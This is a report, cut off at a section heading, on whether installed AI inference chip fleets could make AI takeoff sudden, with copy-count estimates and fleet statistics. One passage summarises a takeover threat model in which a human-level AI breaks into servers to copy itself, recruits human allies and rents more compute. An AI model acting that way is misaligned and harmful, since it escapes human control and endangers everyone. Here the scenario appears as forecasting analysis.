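# Could chip fleets built to serve AI customers make takeoff sudden?

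## What an inference fleet is and why it could be an overhang

An inference fleet is the installed computer chips that a company, or the world, uses to run trained AI models. These chips mostly serve customers, such as people who ask a chatbot questions or programmers who give work to a coding tool. AI companies and the cloud providers that rent them computing power have installed millions of them. Forecasters care about the size of the fleets because, if someone trains a model that can do a skilled professional's work, data centres may already have the chips and power to run a very large number of copies.

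Forecasters call this kind of reserve an overhang: a stock of some input that has built up without being used for a particular purpose, and that people can quickly apply to that purpose once a missing piece arrives. Steve Newman gives the example of the World Wide Web in Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). The web went from an obscure technical standard to a household name very quickly, and Newman says this was because offices and homes already had computers, many of them with modems. Hardly anyone had bought this equipment with the web in mind.

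### Training, inference and the chips that do both

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, used to predict what comes next in a text. Training sets the weights. A training program feeds the model text in tokens (units of about three quarters of an English word), compares each prediction with the token that actually followed, and adjusts the weights to improve the prediction. Later stages of training reward good answers instead of good predictions, but the cycle of output and correction is much the same. Inference is running the trained model to produce output, with the weights fixed. A company can load the same weights onto as many groups of chips as it has, and each group runs a separate copy of the model.

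Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying big tables of numbers, which graphics processors and similar AI chips do very fast. Training also includes inference, because the model has to produce an output before the program can correct it. A chip that helped to train a model can therefore usually help to run it. Switching chips that already serve customers to a better model is easier, since they would still be doing inference, just with different weights.

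Existing chips would not always add to an overhang. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that AI chips now differ so much in memory, number formats and basic operations that a FLOP (one arithmetic operation, the usual unit for counting computing power) no longer means the same thing on each of them. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) gives the older example of 32-bit processors, which can address only 4 gigabytes of memory and so cannot run larger models, no matter how many of the processors exist. If human-level AI turned out to need some comparably new kind of hardware, the existing stock would not count, and the overhang would be small until factories had made enough of the new kind.

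*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) suggests that AI companies slow down by moving computing power from research on more capable models to other uses, such as serving customers. In its example, a company cuts the share of its computing power used for capabilities research from 64 to 19 percent and raises the share used to serve customers from 19 to 51 percent. The plan works only if the same chips can do both, and chips that can be moved to serving customers can presumably be moved back to research.

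### Fast and slow takeoff

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. Here, a takeoff is fast if it takes months or less, and slow if it takes years and is visible in the economy beforehand. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* popularized much of this vocabulary, used different thresholds. According to Grace's summary in *Superintelligence 6* (2014), his fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, his moderate one months or years, and his slow one decades or centuries. A two-year takeoff is therefore moderate in Bostrom's terms but slow here. Bostrom measured takeoff from the arrival of human-level AI, while the AI researcher Paul Christiano also includes the acceleration before it.

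In this report, a human-level model is one that can do nearly all the cognitive work of a skilled professional. The best models of late 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved long-open problems in mathematics, but they do not yet reliably do nearly all of a professional's work. The gap has been closing quickly. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a summer of "extraordinary yet unsettling leaps in capabilities".

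Bostrom's model of takeoff shows where a fleet would enter:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort put into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom treated hardware as a source of low recalcitrance, because a project might grow by orders of magnitude by buying more of it. A fleet that could run copies of a human-level AI would also increase optimization power, because the copies could work on AI research.

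Grace doubted that such a useful resource would still be unused when human-level AI arrived. If hardware is cheap and helpful, and can partly substitute for good software, developers should already have used a lot of it by then. One reader replied that the ability to use the resource might jump suddenly, but granted that the jump would then need explaining. Grace's objection applies only partly to inference fleets. Nobody can use the chips to run a human-level model until one exists, so they remain untapped for that purpose. But they are already running weaker models, and the more useful work those models do, the smaller the step when a better model replaces them on the same chips.

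### How the word "overhang" changed its meaning

The idea of a hardware overhang is older than the term. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky (2008) argued that computing hardware was far ahead of AI theory, so that "getting AI right could produce a huge, discontinuous jolt". Two years later, Anders Sandberg and Carl Shulman used the phrase "hardware overhang" in a conference talk and linked it to the question of what was holding AI back. In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg (2010) set out two cases.

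In a compute-limited arrival, computing power is the constraint, so researchers would build the first human-level AI as soon as they could afford the machine for it. They would have little left over to run more copies, and further growth would have to wait for more hardware. In an idea-limited arrival, the constraint is a missing method. Hardware would keep improving for years while researchers searched for the method, and once they found it they could immediately run many copies, or very fast ones. Sandberg and Shulman concluded that an early arrival should be fairly gradual and a late one sharp, and that it is hard to argue coherently for an arrival that is both late and gradual.

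*Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014) called the idea-limited case a "computing overhang". In this scenario, the algorithms for general intelligence prove very difficult to develop while computing power keeps doubling. When the software arrives, AIs can spread across the existing machines until they outnumber people. *Hardware overhang* (2018), by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, gave the definition that later writers cite most often, in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time someone develops the software. It contrasts this with a world where the software arrives while hardware is still expensive, so the first powerful systems stay rare.

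These accounts share an assumption that doesn't hold for large language models. Sandberg and Shulman assumed that the hardware needed to get a human-level AI was the hardware needed to run one. But training a large language model takes far more hardware than running a single copy. A developer can therefore use all its hardware for the training run, as in the compute-limited case, and still have room for a great many copies afterward. The website If Anyone Builds It, in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, makes this point in reply to people who want to hurry AI development to avoid an overhang. If the bottleneck is the computing power to build AIs, then finishing training frees a large amount of hardware to run them. So a shortage of hardware alone is no longer enough reason to expect that an early arrival would make the change gradual.

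By 2023 many people were instead using "overhang" to mean the backlog that could build up during a pause in AI development. In *Cruxes for overhang* (AI Impacts, 2023), Zach Stein-Perlman wrote that an overhang exists to the extent that leading labs could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and the rules allowed it, especially by enlarging training runs. If a government capped training for some years and then lifted the cap, labs might jump back towards the trend they would otherwise have followed.

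For AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger searched several hundred graphs of technical progress for overhangs and found no good examples. The closest was the land speed record, which stalled in 1939 and rose sharply from 1963, once builders put jet engines in cars, but did not quite reach its earlier trend. This is a reason to doubt that technologies automatically catch up after a pause. It is much less relevant to copying a finished model onto installed chips, which does not involve a technology resuming after a ban.

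The pause sense of "overhang" is relevant again. Axios reported in July 2026 that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development. Arguments in this debate can be unclear about what they claim. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* (2024) separates the claim that a pause would do net harm because of the overhang from the weaker claim that the overhang would make a pause less helpful than it looks.

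*Taboo “compute overhang”* (Stein-Perlman, 2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposed that people drop the term or define it every time, because it was being used in so many ways. Stein-Perlman had asked friends what "hardware overhang" meant and got different answers. The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. Stein-Perlman thought this concept was useless because very little hardware would be enough with good enough methods, so the claim means nothing until someone specifies the methods. Readers added other meanings, including the gap between the computing power needed to build an advanced system and the computing power needed to run it.

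That last sense is close to the one that matters for inference fleets, and it had already become less common by then. A reader commenting under *Cruxes for overhang* objected that much of what people mean by "overhang" is inference, since GPT-4 had probably needed about 10,000 processors to train and about 8 to run. A reply on AI Impacts' blog agreed that the mismatch deserves attention, because one training run can produce a capability that nobody had before and that anyone with the weights can then use on a large scale. But it also said that the absolute cost of running a model matters more than the ratio of training cost to running cost. That seems right, because a model could cost a million times more to train than to run and still be too expensive to run in large numbers.

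### The two overhangs

Two senses of "overhang" matter for whether fleets could make takeoff sudden. The first is a spending overhang, in which investors have spent so little of what they could afford on AI that spending could rise suddenly. Jones (2020) described one in *Are we in an AI overhang?* OpenAI's GPT-3 had cost an estimated $5 million in computing power to train and perhaps another $10 million in labour, while Google, Amazon and Microsoft were together spending very roughly $100 billion a year on research and capital equipment. Jones thought that, with budgets like those, a company could spend $1 billion or more on a model a hundred times larger as soon as its executives saw the value of doing so.

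An inference overhang exists when enough chips are already installed to run many copies of a human-level model as soon as the first one exists. It can take effect faster than a spending overhang, because money must first buy chips. Jones noted that several companies scaling up a hundredfold at once could use up Nvidia's supply, which manufacturers could hardly expand within months.

Years of heavy investment shrink the spending overhang, but the same investment pays for the inference fleets, which could be an overhang themselves. The shrinking spending overhang is part of why Christiano and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman have seen early investment as making change more gradual.

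### The argument in five premises

The case that fleets could make takeoff sudden rests on five claims.

1. Training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it. The chips from a training run could therefore run many copies of the result, about a million by the estimate of devrandom (2024), in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*. The evidence is in *Why a training run leaves enough hardware for many copies*.

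2. The fleets that serve customers are large and growing. They also have many owners and users: Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's share of the world's working AI computing power at 10 to 15 percent at the end of 2025. *How large the fleets are and who controls them* has the counts.

3. A human-level model could run on these chips in large numbers. This depends on how much useful work a chip yields, the subject of *From chips to tokens to equivalent workers*, and on what each copy costs, the subject of *Why the first human-level systems may be few and expensive*.

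4. Owners could switch the chips to the new work quickly, although customers are already paying for them. See *Whether a busy fleet can be switched to new work*.

5. The added labour would speed up further AI progress. Some delays would remain even with unlimited staff. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* counts among them the roughly three months it takes to train a new leading model. See *What a sudden increase in AI workers could speed up*.

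If all five hold, human-level AI would arrive with a very large workforce almost ready to start, and takeoff could be fast even after years of gradual investment.

A developer that has just finished training a model can run it on the training chips without taking capacity from customers, so a modest version of the argument holds even if premises 2 and 4 are false. There is no such fallback for premise 3. If each copy needs a large share of a data centre to think at a useful speed, the first human-level systems will be scarce whatever the size of the fleet. devrandom also allowed that many weaker models working together might reach human level earlier but use more hardware per system, which would leave a smaller overhang at that point.

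devrandom's readers doubted premise 5 the most. One asked why a million or so more minds should change the course of AI research when the world already has eight billion and so few of them work on it. Others suspected that identical copies would share the same blind spots, or that a large group of them would get more work done without being much smarter than a single copy. devrandom answered that the copies could concentrate on AI research while most people are busy keeping a civilization going, and that anything one copy learned through further training could be passed to all the others at once. Grace had raised a different problem, that overhangs in general are one-off events. Filling a fleet with human-level workers increases labour by a large amount once, and the takeoff stays fast after that only if those workers find improvements quickly enough to keep growth going.

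## Why a training run leaves enough hardware for many copies

The first premise compares the compute needed to train a model with the compute needed to keep one copy running. For language models, a short calculation gives the ratio, and the model's size cancels out.

### The calculation

Let N be the number of weights a model uses for each token, which in some models is only part of the total. To write one token, the chips use each of these weights in about one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes about 2N FLOP. In training, the chips run the model forward on each token, which also takes about 2N FLOP, and then work backward through it to calculate how each weight should change, which takes about 4N. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND FLOP.

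If the run lasts T seconds, the chips do an average of 6ND/T FLOP per second. A copy that writes s tokens per second needs 2Ns FLOP per second. Assuming that the chips are as efficient at writing text as they were at training, the number of copies they can run at once is:

copies = (6ND / T) / (2Ns) = 3D / (Ts)

The model's size, N, cancels because the compute needed to train a model and the compute needed to run it both grow in proportion to N. D/T, the number of training tokens divided by the length of the run, is the number of tokens the chips processed per second during training. The same chips can generate three times as many tokens per second when running the model, and dividing that rate by the speed of one copy gives the number of copies.

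Meta trained Llama 3 70B, a 70-billion-weight model released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. If a run of that size took 90 days, the chips would process about 1.9 million tokens per second in training and could afterward write about 5.8 million per second. At 40 tokens per second for each copy, which is several times faster than most people read, they could run about 145,000 copies. Finishing the run in 11 days would take roughly eight times as many chips, which could run about 1.2 million copies.

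The number of simultaneous copies depends heavily on the length of the run, so it helps to also measure the total output that the training computation could produce. This is 3D tokens, where D is the number of training tokens, however long the run took. For Llama 3 70B, it is 45 trillion tokens, which would take one copy about 36,000 years to write nonstop at 40 tokens per second.

### Where the formula breaks down

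The assumption of equal efficiency is too generous. During training, the whole text already exists, so the chips can work on all its tokens at once. A model writing new text has to finish each token before it starts the next, and the chips spend much of their time fetching numbers from memory instead of multiplying them. AI companies have often charged three to five times as much for tokens a model writes as for tokens it reads, which gives a rough idea of the loss. If the loss were tenfold, the 145,000 copies would fall to 14,500.

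Chips can also run out of memory before they run out of computing power. Copies on the same chips can share one set of weights, but each copy needs its own working memory for the text it has read and written so far. The formula leaves out this limit, which matters most for long tasks, as *From chips to tokens to equivalent workers* explains.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, also changes the calculation, because much of the computation is inference: the model's own attempts at problems. Each token that the model writes and then learns from takes about 8N FLOP, 2N for the writing and 6N for the learning. If the program discards most attempts without learning from them, the average falls toward 2N per token. If D is the number of tokens the model writes in training, the 3 in the formula becomes a number between 1 and 4.

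If a training run is mostly reinforcement learning, the end of training is also a less abrupt change, because the chips have already been running a great many copies of the nearly finished model on practice problems. When training ends, the developer can run a similar or somewhat larger number of copies on real problems. The estimate needs less correction for efficiency, because the chips were already generating text, which is slow.

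Finally, D is partly a commercial choice. With a fixed training budget, a developer can train a large model on fewer tokens or a smaller model on more. By a common rule of thumb, about 20 tokens per weight gives the best model for a given training budget. Llama 3 70B had more than 200. Developers go well past 20 because a smaller model is cheaper to run for customers, and the savings can repay the extra training. If a developer halves the size of the model and doubles the number of tokens, the training cost stays the same, but the same chips can run twice as many copies. Serving customers therefore gives developers a reason to make models that need less hardware per copy, which adds to a possible overhang even before anyone counts the chips bought to serve those customers.

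The number of copies that the training chips can run also tends to grow with the size of the training run. A reader of *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* pointed out that developers usually train larger models on more data. If the data grows in proportion to the number of weights, a hundred times more training compute means ten times the weights and ten times the tokens. If training takes the same amount of time, the chips used for it could then run ten times as many copies.

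### The published estimates

The best-known early estimate comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, who published it in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* on the blog Cold Takes in 2022. It uses figures based on a report by Ajeya Cotra, which estimated the computation needed for advanced AI partly by comparison with biological brains. Karnofsky assumed that the first human-level system would arrive around 2036, take 10^30 FLOP to train and need 10^14 FLOP per second to run. At that rate, the computation used for training could run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. Whoever trained the system could therefore use the same amount of computation to run several hundred million copies for a year each.

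That would be 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population and more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google. The estimate spreads the copies' work over a year, but if the training run took 90 days, the same chips could run about 1.3 billion copies at once. Karnofsky treated the estimate as a starting point, since the copies could earn money to rent more hardware or find ways to run more copies on the hardware they had. The calculation also assumes one system trained in one enormous run, a scenario Cotra's report used to set bounds rather than as a literal prediction.

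*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) uses an economic model to estimate how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to being able to automate all of them. In this model, automating a task requires both an AI that can do it and the computing power to run enough copies to replace the people doing it now. The number of copies is therefore part of the definition of takeoff, although Davidson found that a shortage of copies rarely held automation back.

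Davidson's best guesses were that, with 2020 methods, a system that could do nearly all cognitive tasks as well as a professional would take 10^36 FLOP to train and 10^16 FLOP per second to run. Together with some other assumptions, these guesses imply that people could run about 10 trillion such systems by the time they had trained the first. That number follows if the training run lasts about four months, or 10^7 seconds. Better methods would reduce the computation needed for training, but the ratio of training to running computation stays the same only if they reduce the computation needed to run the system by the same factor.

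The longer *Takeoff speeds report* behind Davidson's summary gives a much lower figure in a footnote. When AI in its simulations can first do all cognitive tasks, the available compute is typically "not too far off" being enough to run 1 billion systems, and it is enough for 10 billion within two years. The 10 trillion figure instead comes from Davidson's best guesses for the compute needed to train and run such an AI, so the two don't have to match. Still, they come from the same project and differ by a factor of at least ten thousand, which is a good reason not to rely much on either.

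*We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (devrandom, 2024) based its estimate of about a million copies on a cluster of about 24,000 Nvidia H100s that Meta had used to train Llama 3 70B. It assumed that each H100 could run the model at about 2,000 tokens per second. The whole cluster could then write 48 million tokens per second, enough for 1.2 million copies at 40 tokens per second each. The formula gives about the same number if the training run took about 11 days. Training takes three times as much computation per token as writing, so the cluster would train on 16 million tokens per second and get through 15 trillion tokens in about 11 days.

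The main objection to this estimate is that it counts arithmetic and ignores memory. Running 1.2 million copies on 24,000 chips means 50 copies per chip, each with its own working memory. A human-level model might also be far larger than Llama 3 70B. If it had 100 trillion weights, and each copy's working memory were only 1 percent the size of the weights, a million copies would need something like 10 million chips. A model this large would also need a far larger training cluster, so the ratio might hold, but training and writing use memory differently, and a cluster with enough chips to train the model could still have too little memory to run a million copies. I don't think the objection means there would be few copies in general, but 1.2 million looks like an upper bound for that cluster, especially on work that requires keeping a lot of text in memory.

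devrandom also had to assume that a human-level model would have about the same ratio of training to running costs as Llama 3. In support, the post compared the model's training data with what a person takes in while growing up. Twenty years of mostly visual input at about 10 million bits per second comes to 6 × 10^15 bits, against roughly 2 × 10^14 bits for Llama 3's training text. On this rough comparison a child receives about 25 times as much data as the model, so there is no obvious reason to expect human-level AI to need much less data than current models. But the raw number of bits says little about how much anyone learns from them. If researchers found a way to learn from a hundredth of the data, using a correspondingly smaller cluster, that cluster could run only a hundredth as many copies. devrandom did acknowledge that a change of method could shrink training clusters and with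 them the overhang.

Two months after Llama 3 came out, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a much higher figure in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of Situational Awareness. He expected that by 2027 AI companies could run perhaps 100 million "human-researcher-equivalents" day and night. He counted the chips that serve customers as well as those used for training, and expected tens of millions in total. He assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens per minute, and that the cost per token of the best models would stay roughly the same as they improved. He called the thinking speed a rough order-of-magnitude estimate and said the exact totals didn't matter much.

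According to the essay, a company might also increase the speed of each copy from about 5 to about 100 times that of a human by running only 1 million copies. Together, these copies would do as much thinking as 100 million people, at least on work that doesn't have to wait for experiments or other people.

The estimate that has reached the widest audience comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) repeats a definition of "powerful AI" from an October 2024 essay. Part of the definition is that the resources used to train the model can run "millions of instances of it" at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei said this matched projected cluster sizes by about 2027, but he gave no calculation. The 2026 essay then asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. Fortune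 (2026) reported the two figures together, but only the first is a claim about hardware, since the 50 million people belong to a thought experiment about national security.

### Why the estimates are so far apart

The estimates range from about a million to 10 trillion, but they don't all count the same thing.

| Estimate | Computing power counted | What one unit does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
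| Karnofsky, 2022 | The computation used for training, spread over a year | Runs at 10^14 FLOP/s | Several hundred million |
| Davidson, 2023 | Computing power available when training is complete | Runs at 10^16 FLOP/s with 2020 methods | About 10 trillion |
| devrandom, 2024 | About 24,000 H100s | Writes 40 tokens per second | 1.2 million |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Training clusters and inference fleets in 2027 | Thinks at 100 tokens per minute | Perhaps 100 million |
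| Amodei, 2024 and 2026 | The resources used for training, around 2027 | Works at 10 to 100 times human speed | "Millions" |

The largest differences come from how hard Karnofsky and Davidson expected human-level AI to be to train. The computation used to train Llama 3 70B could run one copy for about 36,000 years. The equivalent figure is about 300 million years under Karnofsky's assumptions and about 3 trillion under Davidson's. Training Llama 3 70B took around 6 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6ND rule, so Karnofsky's imagined run is about 160,000 times larger. Both expected training to take enormously more computation than running the trained model. One possible reason is that a model may have to learn from tasks that each take a long time to complete. If it must run for days or months before getting feedback, each lesson uses a lot of computation, but the finished model doesn't need any more computation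 to run.

These two estimates therefore depend on human-level AI taking a great deal of computation to train. If it needs only somewhat more than the best models of late 2026, the hardware used to train it will be able to run fewer copies than Karnofsky or Davidson calculated. This gives some support to Sandberg and Shulman's argument that an early arrival should be more gradual.

Aschenbrenner's figure is about eighty times devrandom's, mostly because Aschenbrenner counts human-equivalents and devrandom counts copies. A human thinking at 100 tokens per minute produces about 1.7 tokens per second, while one of devrandom's copies produces 40. Aschenbrenner's 100 million human-equivalents together produce about 167 million tokens per second. That equals the output of about 4 million copies at devrandom's speed, compared with devrandom's 1.2 million.

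The remaining gap is surprisingly small, given how much more hardware Aschenbrenner counted. If just 10 million chips produced those 167 million tokens per second, each would produce about 17 per second, compared with 2,000 in devrandom's estimate. Aschenbrenner's figures thus imply a model that needs more than a hundred times as much chip time per token. That seems more realistic for the first human-level model than the chip time needed by a 70-billion-weight model from 2024, but it also means that the two estimates agree partly by accident, because Aschenbrenner's much larger fleet is offset by a model that needs more computation.

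Amodei's estimate of millions of copies is close to devrandom's, and multiplying it by 10 to 100 for speed gives tens or hundreds of millions of human-equivalents, in the same range as Aschenbrenner's estimate. This similarity is weak confirmation at best, because none of these conversions establishes that a token from a human-level model is worth as much as a token of human thought. If a model needed thousands of tokens for something a person sees at a glance, all the totals would be much smaller.

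### How many copies the argument needs

Karnofsky used the large population to argue that AIs with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity if they worked together against it, but the conclusion doesn't depend on that number. In an appendix, he considered a world in which people deliberately run very few human-level AIs. One of them might still break into enough servers to copy itself, recruit a few human allies, and earn money to rent more computing power. Karnofsky borrowed Carl Shulman's description of such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". The AI could begin with a handful of copies, so the outcome depends on how much computing power it could get later and whether anyone would notice and stop it.

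Several hundred million copies might also be hard to use. No organization has ever hired nearly that many workers in a year. Research and trading can happen entirely on computers, but turning an invention into a product often means building it, testing it with customers and getting a regulator's approval. The owner of the first human-level model could easily run out of well-defined work for the copies before running out of chips.

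The number of copies matters more for the speed of takeoff, where it is useful to compare it with the number of people who now improve AI. Aschenbrenner put the research staff of a leading company at a few hundred in 2024, while Davidson put the number of people working on software for the most advanced AI in the tens of thousands. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argued that soon after AI can do all the work of AI research, developers could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, which is a much weaker claim than that they could run 100 million copies.

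At the low end, a training cluster may not have room for enough copies. Suppose the formula gives 145,000 copies, but inefficiency cuts that number by nine-tenths. The remaining 14,500 would still be dozens of times the research staff Aschenbrenner described, and each would write faster than a person thinks, but they wouldn't outnumber Davidson's tens of thousands. Davidson warned that if human-level AI takes less than 10^28 FLOP to train, there may be too few copies to speed up research much. At Davidson's figure of 10^16 FLOP per second for each copy, the cluster for a four-month training run of that size could run about 100,000 copies, close to the result for Llama 3 70B with a 90-day run. A system that needed so little training would probably also take less compute to run, so the cluster could run more copies. If it didn't, the developer would need far more chips than its training cluster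 has, and the quickest way to get them would be to use the fleets already serving customers.

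## How large the fleets are and who controls them

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that by the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s. The roughly 24,000 H100s behind devrandom's figure of 1.2 million copies would be about 0.1 percent of that stock. But no single company controls the stock, some of the chips weren't running yet, and more than half of those that were running were probably doing work for someone other than the leading AI developers.

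Fleet sizes here are given in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calculates a chip's H100-equivalent by dividing the number of 8-bit operations the chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, which is about 2 × 10^15. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit measures peak arithmetic speed and does not account for memory.

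### The lag between buying a chip and running it

The count of chips sold comes mostly from chipmakers' revenue. Nvidia records revenue when it delivers the hardware, often to a server builder rather than the company that will use it. Someone then has to assemble the servers, ship them and install them in a data centre with enough power and cooling. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that getting from delivery to paid use took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks.

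If the typical lag is three months, the chips running at the end of 2025 were those sold by the end of September, about 16 million H100-equivalents. If it is six months, the figure is about 12 million. The difference is large because sales are growing so fast. On these numbers, 40 percent of all the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025 was sold in the second half of that year.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) acknowledges that using a single lag for all chips is a simplification. In early 2025, overheating server racks delayed many installations of Nvidia's GB200 chips by months. Lags also vary between buyers. If two-thirds of chips wait a year in storage and the rest are used immediately, applying a one-year lag to all of them would underestimate the running fleet, because it would miss the chips already in use from the latest and largest deliveries.

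The chips not yet in use also matter for takeoff. At the end of 2025 they amounted to between 4 and 8 million H100-equivalents, several times what OpenAI was using. If a human-level model had arrived then, the fleets available to run it would have kept growing for months as these chips came online, even with no new orders.

### Who uses the chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little computing power and rent nearly all they use. Ownership is therefore a poor guide to who could run a new model on AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates who uses them.

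| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, end of 2025 | 90 percent range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own disclosures of power capacity |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips and an estimate of DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | A memo by OpenAI on Anthropic's power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips and an estimate of the lab's share |
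| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Company statements about its data centres |

The estimates for the five developers add up to 6.1 million, or 38 percent of the 16 million running worldwide under a three-month lag. A six-month lag would reduce the world total to 12 million, but it would also lower the estimates for Google and Meta, because those are based on the chips the companies bought. The five developers' share would then be about 47 percent, still just under half.

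OpenAI's figure is the best supported. The company disclosed that its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To convert power into chips, Epoch AI assumed that each year's new capacity held the same mix of chips that Nvidia was then selling. An H100 needs about 1.45 kilowatts, including its share of the server and other equipment, so 1.9 gigawatts could power about 1.3 million of them. A GB200 needs about 2.1 kilowatts but counts as 2.5 H100s, so a fleet of only GB200s would equal about 2.3 million H100s. The assumed mix gives an estimate of 1.74 million H100-equivalents. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, $16.3 billion in 2025, gives a similar figure of 1.64 million.

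The Anthropic estimate starts from a less reliable source, a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI has an interest in how investors see its rival. Some independent evidence supports the estimate. Two Amazon campuses that probably serve mainly Anthropic held 500,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents, and Anthropic also rents many chips elsewhere. In April 2026 Anthropic said it was using more than a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which would be about 660,000 H100-equivalents.

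The main difficulty with Google and Meta is estimating how each company divides its chips internally. Google had perhaps 3.4 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025. Its chief financial officer has said that about half of its machine-learning capacity went to Google Cloud, which rents chips to outside customers but also runs Google's Gemini models for businesses. Epoch estimates that DeepMind gets about 35 percent of the cloud half and 57 percent of the other half, or 46 percent overall, but says this involves significant guesswork. Outside analysts estimate that Meta used roughly half of its chips in 2025 for recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see.

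### How fast the fleets are growing

The world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025. OpenAI's fleet quadrupled that year, as it had in 2024, as its power capacity tripled and newer chips did more arithmetic per watt. Anthropic's fleet may have grown almost sixfold in 2025, from about 209,000 H100-equivalents, although the starting figure is uncertain.

The leading developers' fleets can't grow faster than the world's stock of chips for long, because developers can't use more chips than exist. Epoch AI gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 percent of the world's computing power and quadruple their fleets every year while the world's stock triples. Their share grows by a third each year, doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80 percent after five. From then on, their fleets could grow only about as fast as the world's stock.

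Growth in the total stock of AI computing power could speed up to fourfold a year only if investment more than doubled annually, even with better chips. Investment in AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, nearly 1 percent of the world's economic output. Epoch considers such increases feasible only if AI has by then started to speed up economic growth dramatically. OpenAI's plans already imply some slowing. It expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, and if that means 12, its power capacity would be growing about 2.5-fold a year instead of threefold.

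The developers' spending showed little sign of slowing in 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI's spending has been growing about threefold a year, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. In 2025, Epoch AI expected growth to slow soon, because every tenfold increase in scale seemed to lengthen projects by about a year. That may still happen, but so far OpenAI's spending growth has sped up, from about 2.2-fold in the year to mid-2025.

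The number of chips this money bought is harder to estimate. Long contracts cost about $1.30 to $1.60 per H100-equivalent hour in August 2025, and rental prices rose by about 30 percent in 2026. Applying that increase to the contract prices gives $1.70 to $2.10. At those prices, Anthropic's third-quarter spending would rent roughly 2.2 to 2.7 million H100-equivalents, about twice its fleet at the end of 2025. In the spring, some outside forecasters expected Anthropic and OpenAI to reach 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of the year. For Anthropic, that would mean more than 4 million H100-equivalents, so either the forecast was too high, Anthropic pays less than these prices, or much of the capacity was due in the last few months of the year. For OpenAI, the same forecast suggests another fourfold increase, to about 7 million.

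Chip sales give a better idea of the world total. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. When sales grow at a steady rate, the stock's growth rate approaches that rate, so the world's stock should now be growing slightly less than threefold a year. Extrapolating growth of between 2.5-fold and threefold for 2026 gives a total of 50 to 60 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of that year, with about 40 to 45 million running. Useful output may be growing faster than these figures imply, since Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, compares the 4.6-fold increase with a 2.6-fold rise in computing capacity.

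In his 2024 forecast, Aschenbrenner assumed there would be tens of millions of chips in total by 2027, and that many already seem to exist. But if OpenAI reached 7 million chips, that would be only about a sixth of the running total.

Both companies have also promised to spend far more than they do now. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic has committed about $895 billion, mostly to computing and infrastructure. OpenAI has raised its projected spending through 2030 from about $600 billion to $750 billion, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI's planned cloud spending hits $750 billion as computing efforts ramp up* (2026). Hutcheson (2026) argues in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* that a shortage of finance is unlikely to be the first thing to stop growth. But most of this money is for chips that are not yet installed,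 so it doesn't add to the inference overhang for now.

### Why companies build so much serving capacity

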